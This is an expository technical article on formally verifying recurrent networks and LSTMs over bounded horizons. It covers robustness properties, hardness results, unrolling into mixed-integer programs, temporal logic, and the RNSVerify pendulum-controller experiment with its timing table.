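# Formal verification of recurrent neural networks over bounded horizons

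## Recurrent networks and what it means to verify one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. The elements might be words in a sentence, frames of a recording or readings from a sensor. The network keeps a vector called the hidden state, which it combines with each new element to produce the next hidden state. Engineers have used recurrent networks for speech recognition, translation, forecasting and control. Transformers have since replaced them in most language work, but recurrent networks remain in use where computation is scarce or inputs arrive in real time.

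Formally verifying a neural network means proving that it has a stated property for every input in a stated set, which is usually infinite. Most research concerns feed-forward networks, which pass one fixed-size input once through a fixed stack of layers. For a recurrent network, it also matters how many steps the proof covers. This number is called the horizon, written T, and most verifiers for recurrent networks fix it in advance.

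### The recurrent update

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of the result. Much verification research assumes one particular activation, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A plain recurrent network does the same at every step t, with the previous hidden state as a second input:

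h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the previous step, and σ is the activation function. The weights W_h and W_x and the bias b stay the same at every step. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, completes the definition with an initial state h_0 and an output layer that maps each hidden state to an output. A network that labels a whole sequence needs the output only after the last step, but a controller needs one at every step.

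Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has one hidden unit with a ReLU, both weights equal to 1, no bias and an initial state of 0, so the update is h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + x_t), and the output equals the hidden state. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the following:

| Step t | Previous state h_{t−1} | Input x_t | Sum | New state h_t |
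|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

The unit keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. Its final state depends on the order of the inputs. The same four numbers in reverse give the states 0, 0, 1.5 and 2, so the sequence ends at 2 instead of 0.

### The LSTM

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal tends to fade as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and eases this problem by carrying a second vector, the cell state c_t, alongside the hidden state. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, an early method for certifying recurrent classifiers, work from six equations. With h for the hidden state they read:

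| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_ih h_{t−1} + b_i) |
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fh h_{t−1} + b_f) |
| Cell gate | g_t = tanh(W_gx x_t + W_gh h_{t−1} + b_g) |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_ox x_t + W_oh h_{t−1} + b_o) |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) |

In these equations, σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. tanh has a similar shape, with values between −1 and 1, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so an entry near 1 keeps the old value and an entry near 0 erases it. The cell gate computes candidate values, and the input gate sets how much of them enters the cell state. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state.

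Suppose a one-unit LSTM has an old cell state of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5, a cell gate of −0.4 and an output gate of 0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6, and the new hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.46.

The multiplication in i_t ⊙ g_t is the hard part for a verifier because both factors depend on the input and the previous hidden state, so errors in bounding them combine. Ko and colleagues call this cross-nonlinearity. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) still treats it as the main difficulty, and singles out products of a sigmoid and a tanh as a heavy burden on verification. These products are harder to bound than a ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero, because they are curved almost everywhere.

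### Testing, attacking and proving

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong output. The perturbation radius ε limits the size of the change. Under the most common measure, the ℓ∞ norm, each number in the input may move by at most ε from its original value. A classifier is robust at an input if the correct class keeps the highest score under every allowed change. Equivalently, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, stays above zero for all these changes. For sequences, the definition must also specify which steps may change and by how much.

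Testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on such systems had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs (distances, angles, speeds) vary continuously, so no number of samples can rule out a fault at an untested input.

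An attack searches for a harmful perturbation of an input, often by following the gradient of the network's scores. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that input. If it finds none, a better attack may still succeed. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that several defences looked sound until someone designed an attack for them. An attack that succeeds at radius 0.3 shows that the smallest harmful perturbation is no larger than 0.3. A certificate is a proof that the property holds for every input in the stated set, so it gives a lower bound on the size of that perturbation.

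The two bounds can meet. For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the others.

### Three answers, and which of them to trust

Verifiers usually work by looking for a violation. The user describes the allowed inputs and the bad outputs, and the verifier checks whether any allowed input leads to a bad output. For the running total above, Jacoby and colleagues ask whether the output can reach 16 within five steps if every input lies between −3 and 3. It cannot, because the total grows by at most 3 per step and so stays at or below 15. The query has no solution (solvers report "UNSAT"), so the property is true for T = 5. With a horizon of six steps, six inputs of 3 bring the total to 18, so the solver reports "SAT" and that sequence is a counterexample.

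The third possible answer is "unknown", and it often results from over-approximation. Finding the exact set of outputs a network can produce takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their sum as output. The output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately computes that each lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The separate bounds omit the fact that the two units are never positive together. The verifier can therefore prove that the output stays below 2.5, but it returns "unknown" for whether the output stays below 1.5, although that property is also true.

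Such a verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property true, because if the enlarged set contains no bad output, neither does the real set. It is not complete. A complete verifier always answers true or false if given enough time. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that a complete verifier under a time limit also leaves some queries unanswered, but they argue that a user can get more answers by giving it more time. More time may not help a verifier whose approximation is too coarse.

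The collision-avoidance results show all of these outcomes. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder was distant and much slower (a low score marks the preferred advice). Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computation, and ran out of time on 4. A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice in such a situation, was false for 35 networks and true for one. The team later judged the violations acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample refutes the property as written, but people still have to decide whether the network or the property needs correcting.

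Verification researchers treat unsoundness as a much worse failing than incompleteness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition for verification tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, enough to cancel fifteen correct ones.

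Soundness in this sense applies to the network's equations, so a certificate is good evidence about the running program but not quite a proof. Proofs mostly assume exact real numbers, while computers round, and rounding can decide the outcome near a boundary. The 2026 competition reran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs networks that misbehave when deployed although their full-precision versions pass verification, and reports that these networks mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

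### The cost of an exact answer

Even for feed-forward networks, exact verification is hard in a precise sense. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other hard problems. Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired, and they also showed that the hardness persists in networks with a single layer. (Strictly, NP-completeness belongs to the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the mirror-image problem, which Bollig shows to be coNP-complete.)

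ReLUs make verification difficult. Each one is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and a standard linear program settles the query quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations, which is more than 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs in one collision-avoidance network.

The hardness proof shows that, in general, a verifier cannot easily avoid those combinations, because ReLUs can encode a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is to set true-or-false variables so that every clause, an "or" of three variables or their negations, is true. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the values of a clause's three parts. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is then 0 if all three parts are false and 1 otherwise, so a network can add up the satisfied clauses. A second expression, ReLU(r − ½) + ReLU(½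 − r) − ½, equals zero only when r is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero forces the continuous inputs to behave like truth values. (The 2017 version of this second component did not enforce this, which was one of the gaps.) A verifier that can tell whether the sum reaches the number of clauses has therefore solved the puzzle.

Verification is easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues needed about 1.5 million case splits for the 41 proofs above, and often found that fixing a tenth of the ReLUs determined all the others. Tjeng and colleagues used a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, or proves that no solution exists. They gave each ReLU whose state was uncertain a variable that must be 0 or 1. Because many ReLUs cannot change state within a small ε, the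 method could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

None of this transfers directly to an LSTM, whose sigmoids and tanhs can't be split into finitely many linear cases. Bollig presents a logic for stating properties of networks with these activations and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU. Whether an algorithm can decide every statement in this logic is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open problem about real arithmetic with exponentials. Verifiers for LSTMs therefore tend to approximate.

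### A computation with no fixed length

These running times all assume a network of known size. A feed-forward network performs the same number of operations on every input, so the number of ReLUs, and with it the number of cases, is finite and known before the verifier starts. A recurrent network performs one update per step, so a network with 100 hidden units evaluates 100 activations on a one-step sequence and 10,000 on a 100-step sequence. If the sequence length T is fixed, the size is known again, because one can unroll the network by copying it once per step and verify the copies as a single feed-forward network. However, the unrolled network is T times as large, and the worst-case running time is exponential in its size.

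The general problem is undecidable if the sequence may have any length. Bollig proves that no algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network with ReLU hidden units and a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence gets a score of at least one half. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study how the difficulty grows with the horizon. They consider a ReLU network that takes no input after its initial state and applies the same block repeatedly, and ask whether the state can enter a given region within T steps. The problem is NP-complete when T is written in unary, like tally marks, so that a horizon of T steps takes T symbols to write. When T is written in binary, thirty digits are enough to express a horizon of a billion steps, and the problem becomes complete for NEXP, the much larger class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check.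 With no bound on T, it is undecidable. All three results hold even for blocks only four units wide.

These theorems rule out a procedure that works for every network, but we may still be able to prove a property of a particular network for sequences of every length. For example, we can prove that the running total's output never falls below zero.

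## Stating robustness when the input can be of any length

A robustness property for sequences must specify the perturbation radius ε, which steps may change, at which step the output must be correct, the network's initial hidden state, and whether the number of steps may change. Two certificates with the same ε can therefore guarantee very different things.

### The standard property

Let x̄_1, …, x̄_T be a clean sequence of T frames, where a frame is the input at one step. Let F_j be the score of class j after the last frame, and let c be the top class on the clean sequence. The usual robustness property is then:

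for all x_1, …, x_T: if ‖x_t − x̄_t‖ ≤ ε for every t from 1 to T, then F_c(x_1, …, x_T) > F_j(x_1, …, x_T) for every j ≠ c.

Ko and colleagues certify this property by computing a lower bound on the score of class c and an upper bound on every other score. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, the property holds for that ε. A binary search then finds the largest ε that passes, which is the certified radius of that clean sequence.

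The property is local because it concerns one clean sequence. Bollig's version also quantifies over clean inputs, requiring every input within distance ε of any clean input in a set R to have the same top class as that clean input. If R is a finite test set, this is a list of local properties. If R is a connected region that the network divides between two classes, the property is false for every positive ε, because some clean inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. Most certificates therefore concern particular clean sequences.

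### How the changes are spread over time

The standard property gives every frame its own allowance of ε. If all T frames use their full allowance in an ℓp norm, the sequence as a whole, treated as one long vector, moves by T^(1/p) × ε. For the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean distance) the factor is √T. The totals for a per-frame radius of 0.1 are:

| Steps | Total in ℓ1 | Total in ℓ2 | Total in ℓ∞ |
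|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Robustness at the same ε is thus a stronger claim over a longer horizon. This is true even in the ℓ∞ norm, where the total perturbation size stays at 0.1, because more input values can change.

The alternative is a total budget, which limits how far the whole sequence can move. An attacker with a total ℓ2 budget of ε can't move any single frame by more than ε, so a per-frame certificate at ε also covers a total budget of ε. But a total-budget certificate needs a budget of √T × ε to cover a per-frame radius of ε over T steps.

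The running total h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + x_t) shows how much the choice of perturbation bound matters. After 100 clean inputs of 1, the state is 100. If every input may move by 0.1, the final state can be anything from 90 to 110. With a total ℓ2 budget of 0.1, an attacker changes the final state most by moving every input by 0.01 in the same direction, so it ends between 99 and 101. If only one input may move by 0.1, the range is 99.9 to 100.1.

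This arithmetic accounts for part of the fall in certified radii on longer sequences. Ko and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks with 32 hidden units to read a handwritten digit in 4, 7 or 14 frames. The table gives their average ℓ2 radii per frame, and the totals if every frame used its full allowance:

| Frames | Certified radius per frame | Certified total | Attack radius per frame | Attack total |
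|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2026 | 0.41 | 1.377 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 0.1045 | 0.28 | 1.030 | 2.73 |
| 14 | 0.0493 | 0.18 | 0.758 | 2.84 |

Per frame, the attacks needed only about half as much change at 14 frames as at 4. As a total they needed about the same, so the longer networks don't appear to be more fragile overall. The certified total still fell by more than half, which points to looser bounds. (The comparison is rough, since these are averages over separately trained networks.)

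For text, a tiny change to every word is a less natural threat than a change to one word. Ko and colleagues therefore also computed certificates for changes to one frame at a time, keeping the others unchanged. For a question classifier, "mountain" was among the three most sensitive words in a question about a location. For digits recorded as pen strokes, later points tended to tolerate larger changes than earlier ones.

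Single-frame certificates, even taken together, do not prove robustness to changes in several frames at once. Suppose the running total above must stay over 99.85. Changing any one input by 0.1 leaves the total at 99.9 or more, so all 100 single-frame certificates hold, but changing two inputs by 0.1 each can lower it to 99.8.

Each frame of sensor data holds several measurements, or features, so a robustness property must also specify which of them the noise affects. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, distinguish four kinds of noise by whether it affects one feature or all of them, and at one time step or all of them. They set the size of the noise as a percentage of the actual reading, so a reading of zero is never changed.

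### The step at which the answer counts

The standard property concerns only the output after step T. A stronger version requires the right class at every step from 1 to T, and a weaker one requires it in at least one of those steps.

An every-step certificate for length T also covers all shorter lengths if the network reads only forwards, because the output at step s then depends only on the first s frames. If those frames are perturbed in any allowed way and the remaining clean frames are added, the result is an allowed sequence of length T, so the certificate guarantees the right output at step s.

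A last-step certificate for one length does not guarantee robustness at shorter lengths. Suppose the right answer is "high", which the network gives when the running total exceeds 1, and the clean inputs are 1.2 and 3 with ε = 0.5. After two steps the total is at least 0.7 + 2.5 = 3.2, so the last-step property holds for T = 2. After one step the total can be as low as 0.7, so the property is false for T = 1.

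The "at some step" version suits an alarm that has to sound within a time limit. It requires every perturbed sequence to have a step with the right output, but that step can differ from one sequence to another.

Networks that predict a number have no top class, so Pal and colleagues check whether the range of possible predictions at each time step lies within allowed bounds. Their networks predict the charge of a battery and the remaining life of a turbine engine. They summarise a series by the percentage of time steps that pass. A score of 95% over 100 steps means five steps have no proof, so only a score of 100% certifies every step. Their second measure counts partial overlap. If the computed range is 0 to 10 and the allowed range is 0 to 9, the step scores 90%. This second measure is useful for comparing networks, but it isn't a certificate.

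### The state at the start

A network that processes a recording usually starts from a known hidden state. For example, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) sets it to zero. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) allows any starting state in a given set, and the property must then hold from every state in that set.

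The larger set makes the property harder to prove. With inputs between −3 and 3, the running total can reach 15 in five steps from a state of 0, but 25 if it may start anywhere between 0 and 10. In return, the proof applies to more situations. If the set contains every hidden state that the network can ever reach, a five-step proof holds for any five consecutive steps of a longer run, however late they come. (Resetting the state to zero at intervals is another way to make a short proof reusable.)

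### Inserted and deleted words

The per-frame distance compares frames at the same position, so it isn't defined for two sequences of different lengths. Replacing a word keeps the length the same, but deleting the second word of a 20-word sentence shortens it and moves the last 18 words one place earlier.

Word replacements fit the standard property quite well. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) represents each word as a vector and finds the smallest box containing the vectors for that word and up to eight near-synonyms. For a 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word, one check covers 9^20 sentences, or about 10^19. The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word, so the check may fail even when every real substitution is harmless.

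A verifier can handle a few insertions or deletions by listing the resulting sequences. Deleting one word from a 20-word sentence gives 20 sequences of 19 words. Inserting one word from a 10,000-word vocabulary gives 21 × 10,000 = 210,000 sequences of 21 words. The verifier can check each sequence as a fixed-length problem, but the list grows very quickly with the number of edits.

Some methods cover a range of lengths directly. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the neural network verification toolbox NNV, describes handling any length between a minimum and a maximum by taking the union of the reachable outputs at each length. This suits a recording that may stop early, but not a sentence that may lose a word from the middle, because every later word then arrives one step sooner.

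Xie and Alanwar remove the maximum for one kind of insertion, text placed before a document. They take a passage, repeat it K times, allow a different perturbation in each copy, and add the document after the copies. One certificate covers every K, including zero. A variant covers any preceding text made from a given set of words or word pieces, although in their tests it was informative mainly when the set had a single member. Both apply to state-space models and similar networks, which multiply each entry of the hidden state by a factor that depends on the input but not on the state.

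### Recordings and streams

For a finished recording, T and the clean frames are known before verification starts. A stream, such as a controller's input readings, has no last step and no finite list of clean inputs. Bollig models systems meant to run forever as functions from infinite input sequences to infinite output sequences.

When the input can be of any length, a property about the last step no longer means anything, so the user has to require something at every step, or at some step. The user also can't centre a ball of radius ε on the clean readings, because nobody knows them in advance. The user can replace the ball with a fixed range, as in the query from Jacoby and colleagues where every input lies between −3 and 3, or with a model of the environment that produces the readings.

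The correct output needs a new definition too. With a recording, one run of the network on the clean frames gives the class c, which is then a constant in the property. With a stream, the user can either compare a clean run with a perturbed one at every step, which roughly doubles the size of the problem, or state directly which outputs are acceptable, such as a speed below a limit.

An infinite input can also have a last step if it extends into the past. Xie and Alanwar define the output for an infinitely long preceding text as the limit of the outputs as K grows. They have a tighter certificate that applies only to this limit. A guarantee for any finite K, even a thousand copies, requires the looser certificate that covers every K.

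### Why verifiers fix the horizon

Once T is fixed, the property involves finitely many variables. Over 50 steps, a network with 20 features per frame and 100 hidden units has 1,000 input variables and 5,000 hidden-state variables. Akintunde and colleagues prove that unrolling the network for n steps preserves its output on every sequence of length n. Their method is therefore complete, but only for runs up to a chosen length.

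Without a value for T, the list of variables has no end, and a proof must cover infinitely many steps at once. Xie and Alanwar observe that earlier verifiers for recurrent networks either take inputs of a given length or use invariants but still fix the horizon in advance.

Checking several horizons one by one doesn't remove the limit on length. The NNV tutorial tests a small classifier at 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, repeating the same clean frame and letting each copy move independently by 0.01. It recomputes the clean class at each horizon and checks only the final output, so a pass at 20 steps doesn't establish robustness at 15 or 21. According to the tutorial, longer horizons also end in "unknown" more often, because more inputs are perturbed and the over-approximation accumulates.

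### Temporal operators

Temporal logic is a compact notation for statements about what happens at different steps. Its basic parts are conditions on a single step, such as "the position is at most 10". Operators then place these conditions in time:

| Operator | Notation | Meaning at the current step | Finitely many steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X A | A holds one step later | Yes |
| Until within k | A U≤k B | B holds now or within k steps, and A holds at every step before then | Yes |
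| Always | G A | A holds now and at every later step | Only if the sequence is finite |
| Eventually | F A | A holds now or at some later step | Only if the sequence is finite |

Repeating "next" lets a formula refer to any fixed step. For a cart on a track, Akintunde and colleagues give the example X⁵(position ≤ 10), which means that the cart is within 10 units of the start after five steps. "Until within k" is shorthand for combinations of "next". For k = 2, it means that B holds now, or A holds now and B holds one step later, or A holds both now and one step later and B holds two steps later.

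The versions of robustness are easy to write in temporal logic. If "correct" means that the right class has the highest score, last-step robustness at T = 6 is X⁵(correct), counting from the first step. For a stream, G(correct) requires the right answer at every step. F(G(correct)) allows early mistakes but requires the right answer at every step from some point on.

That last formula nests one operator inside another, which the logic of Akintunde and colleagues does not permit. Hosseini and colleagues allow nesting, along with "always" and "eventually" over infinite runs, but they prove that no algorithm can decide every such property. Many ordinary requirements need nesting. One of Bollig's examples is that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, its value falls back below the threshold in the near future.

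These two logics describe agents whose actions affect their later inputs, so there is no clean sequence to perturb, and neither logic uses ε. The uncertainty comes from a set of starting conditions and, for Hosseini and colleagues, from an environment that may respond to the same action in several ways. The agent is robust if the formula holds on every path that can result.

### Robustness as a pre-condition and a post-condition

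A temporal logic designed for the inputs and outputs of recurrent networks can also express the ε-ball. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (*Journal of Computer Science and Technology*, 2024), Liang, Liu and colleagues write x for the vector at the current step and Xx for the vector at the next. They combine two formulas with a network N in the form (φ{N}ψ)_k, which means that if the pre-condition φ holds for an input sequence of length k, the post-condition ψ must hold for the output sequence. This form resembles a Hoare triple, a standard way to specify computer programs.

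For a two-class network and three steps, robustness looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

- φ: every entry of x − x̄_1, Xx − x̄_2 and XXx − x̄_3 lies between −ε and ε
- ψ: XX(first score > second score)

Replacing the two "next" operators in ψ with G requires the property to hold at every step, and replacing them with F requires it to hold at some step. To state robustness to changes in a single frame, the user sets the other frames equal to their clean values in φ.

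Liang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed k, every formula in the logic reduces to linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". With k = 3, G(correct) becomes three inequalities joined by "and". They acknowledge that a user could write the inequalities directly, so at a fixed length the logic is only a convenience. Formulas can also be misleading because, at the end of the sequence, Xx refers to a step that doesn't exist and takes the value zero. The formula G(Xx ≥ x) looks like "the values never decrease", but it is false for the sequence 1, 2, 3 because the last comparison is 0 ≥ 3.

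The triple has a yes-or-no form and a quantitative form, which gives the share of the reachable output set, by volume, that satisfies ψ. For one network with two features and three steps, increasing the first feature of the third frame by up to 0.05 never changed the class. An increase of up to 0.10 could change it, but 70.5% of the output set still had the right class.

This percentage is a share of the output range, and it is easy to misread as the chance that a random input gets the right answer. For example, a network that maps an input x between 0 and 1 to ReLU(10x − 9) has outputs that fill the range from 0 to 1. Half of that range lies above 0.5, but only the 5% of inputs above 0.95 produce outputs in that half.

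The pre-condition need not involve a clean sequence. Liang and colleagues checked whether a network assigns every increasing sequence of three numbers to its second class. It did not, as only 17.4% of the output set satisfied the condition. They proved that another network chooses the second class whenever the first input is no larger than the second input. Each check took less than half a second, but the networks were tiny, had random weights and processed only three steps. No network in the paper processed more than six steps, and the team left sequences of unbounded length to future work.

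## Exact verification by unrolling: a pendulum controller checked for eight steps

For a fixed horizon, the simplest exact method is to unroll the recurrent network and give the result to a verifier for feed-forward networks. Akintunde and colleagues built RNSVerify to do this and tried it on a network that has to keep a pendulum upright. Unlike a classifier, this controller affects its own next input, which is the pendulum's new position, so the verifier has to model both the network and the pendulum.

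### Two ways to unroll

In the unrolled network, copy t of the hidden layer computes h_t from h_{t−1} and frame t, and copy n feeds the output layer. The unrolled network gives the same output as the recurrent network, by induction. If copy t−1 produces h_{t−1}, then copy t applies the same weights and ReLU to the same numbers as the recurrent network does at step t, so it produces h_t. The equivalence holds only for sequences of exactly n frames, because the input layer has a fixed size.

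An ordinary feed-forward network takes in all its inputs at the first layer, and each later layer sees only the layer before it. The fourth frame therefore has to wait through three layers before the network uses it. Akintunde and colleagues give two constructions:

- **Input on start:** the first layer multiplies every frame by W_x at once. The products then wait, and each hidden layer adds one of them to W_h h_{t−1}.
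- **Input on demand:** the original frames wait, and each layer multiplies a frame by W_x when it needs it.

In both cases the nodes that hold waiting values must skip the ReLU, which would turn negative values into zero.

The two constructions compute the same function but differ in size. Input on start carries waiting products, which have one entry per hidden unit, while input on demand carries waiting frames, which have one entry per input reading. With two readings per frame, 16 hidden units and eight frames, the layers before the output have 576 nodes in total with input on start and 184 with input on demand. With 40 readings per frame and four hidden units, input on start would be smaller. Jacoby and colleagues count only the copied hidden units, which add 112 nodes to the original network for 16 units and eight steps.

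### One binary variable per ReLU

RNSVerify turns the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program. It takes its encoding from earlier work on controllers without memory by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y the ReLU's output. The encoding adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

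| Inequality | Effect if δ = 0 (active) | Effect if δ = 1 (inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ z | y ≥ z | z ≤ 0, since y = 0 |
| y ≤ z + Mδ | y ≤ z | none |
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≤ M(1 − δ) | none | y ≤ 0 |

When δ = 0, the inequalities force y = z, and when δ = 1, they force y = 0. Together, these cases allow exactly the pairs (z, y) that a ReLU can produce.

This is true only if M is larger than any size z can reach. Suppose M is 2 but z can be 3. Then δ = 0 requires y to be 3 and also at most 2, while δ = 1 requires z to be at most 0. The program has no solution for a run the real network can perform, so the verifier could "prove" a false property.

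Making M larger than necessary keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver. The solver first lets δ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but admits false solutions. If z is −1, the correct output is 0, but a fractional δ allows y to be as high as 0.5 when M = 2 and 4.5 when M = 10. The solver removes these false solutions by branching, fixing δ at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in another.

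The pendulum's motion must also be encoded as linear constraints, but it involves a sine, which is not linear. The team therefore trained a ReLU network to imitate the motion and encoded that network in the same way. RNSVerify's answers are exact for the imitation pendulum. In 2018 Akintunde and colleagues warned that the imitation error matters more as the number of steps grows. They suggested several ways to measure it, including an average over sample points, which does not bound the worst error. They also noted that the solver's rounding could in theory produce invalid results, though they had not seen any.

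### Checking "after k steps" and "until"

To check that a condition C holds after k steps, RNSVerify starts with constraints that define the allowed initial states. For each step, it adds constraints for the controller's observation, the unrolled network's output and the environment's response. Finally, it adds the negation of C and runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample in the form of a complete run.

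The procedure for "C₁ until C₂ within k steps" follows only the runs that have not yet satisfied C₂. At each step from 0 to k it does the following:

1. It adds the negation of C₂. If no run remains, every run has reached C₂ in time, and the answer is true.
2. It checks whether any remaining run violates C₁. If one does, the answer is false.
3. Otherwise it extends the remaining runs by one step.

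If some run still hasn't satisfied C₂ at step k, the answer is false.

Suppose a cart starts at position 0 and moves forward 1 to 3 units per step. C₂ is "the position is at least 3" and C₁ is "the position is at most 5". The runs that have not yet satisfied C₂ lie between 1 and 3 after one step and between 2 and 3 after two. After three steps none remain, so the property is true for k = 3. It is false for k = 2, because two moves of 1 reach only position 2. If C₁ is instead "the position is at most 2", the procedure stops after one step, because a first move of 2.5 violates C₁ before C₂ is satisfied.

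### The pendulum experiment

The controller was a ReLU network with 16 hidden units. The team trained it by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the network learns to score each available action. It chose whichever of its two actions, a push of 1 to the left or right, had the higher score. Its input at each step was the whole history of angles and angular speeds.

The pendulum could start at any angle from 0 (upright) to π/64 radians (about 2.8 degrees) to the right, moving right at any speed from 0 to 0.3 radians per second. The team checked whether the pendulum would be no further left than a given limit after n steps, using four limits for every n from 1 to 8. Each simulation step lasts 0.05 seconds, so eight steps cover 0.4 seconds.

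With a limit of π/70 (0.045 radians), the property failed at step 3. The counterexample starts with the pendulum upright and at rest. The controller can't apply zero force, so it has to push left or right, and it pushes left three times in a row. By the equations of motion from the 2018 work, the angle goes from 0 to −0.008, −0.023 and −0.046. RNSVerify reported the same final angle, so the imitation pendulum was accurate on this run. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining a controller that fails this way and verifying it again.

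The table shows the size of the problem and the solving time in seconds for the widest and the narrowest limit:

| Steps | Constraints, on start | Constraints, on demand | Limit π/10, on start | Limit π/10, on demand | Limit π/70, on start | Limit π/70, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 336 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 911 | 766 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.253 |
| 3 | 1,806 | 1,306 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.125 |
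| 4 | 3,101 | 1,971 | 2.578 | 2.176 | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 4,876 | 2,776 | 20.57 | 10.04 | 0.663 | 0.294 |
| 6 | 7,211 | 3,736 | 73.97 | 13.99 | 23.99 | 0.359 |
| 7 | 10,186 | 4,866 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 13,881 | 6,181 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 |

(For two steps with input on start, the paper prints 736 constraints, which is also its number of variables in that row. The other seven values follow an exact cubic, and 911 is the value that fits it.)

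The constraint count grows with the cube of the number of steps, although a single unrolled network has only one hidden layer per step. This is because the controller acts at every step, and RNSVerify adds an unrolled network of length 1 for the first action, another of length 2 for the second, and so on, recomputing the early hidden states each time. Eight steps need 36 copies of the hidden layer instead of eight, plus the waiting values. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) removed this repetition by defining each hidden state from the one before. Hosseini and colleagues report that this encoding later reached ten steps on a larger network for which RNSVerify ran out of time at six.

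Input on demand was usually faster, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. The paper says it was faster in all cases, but its own figures show it slightly slower in five of the 32 comparisons, all at two or three steps.

### Why a longer horizon can take less time

Every extra step adds constraints, but solving time can still fall if the property is false over the longer horizon, because the solver can stop as soon as it finds one run that violates the property. To prove a property, the solver must rule out every combination of ReLU states, either one by one or in groups.

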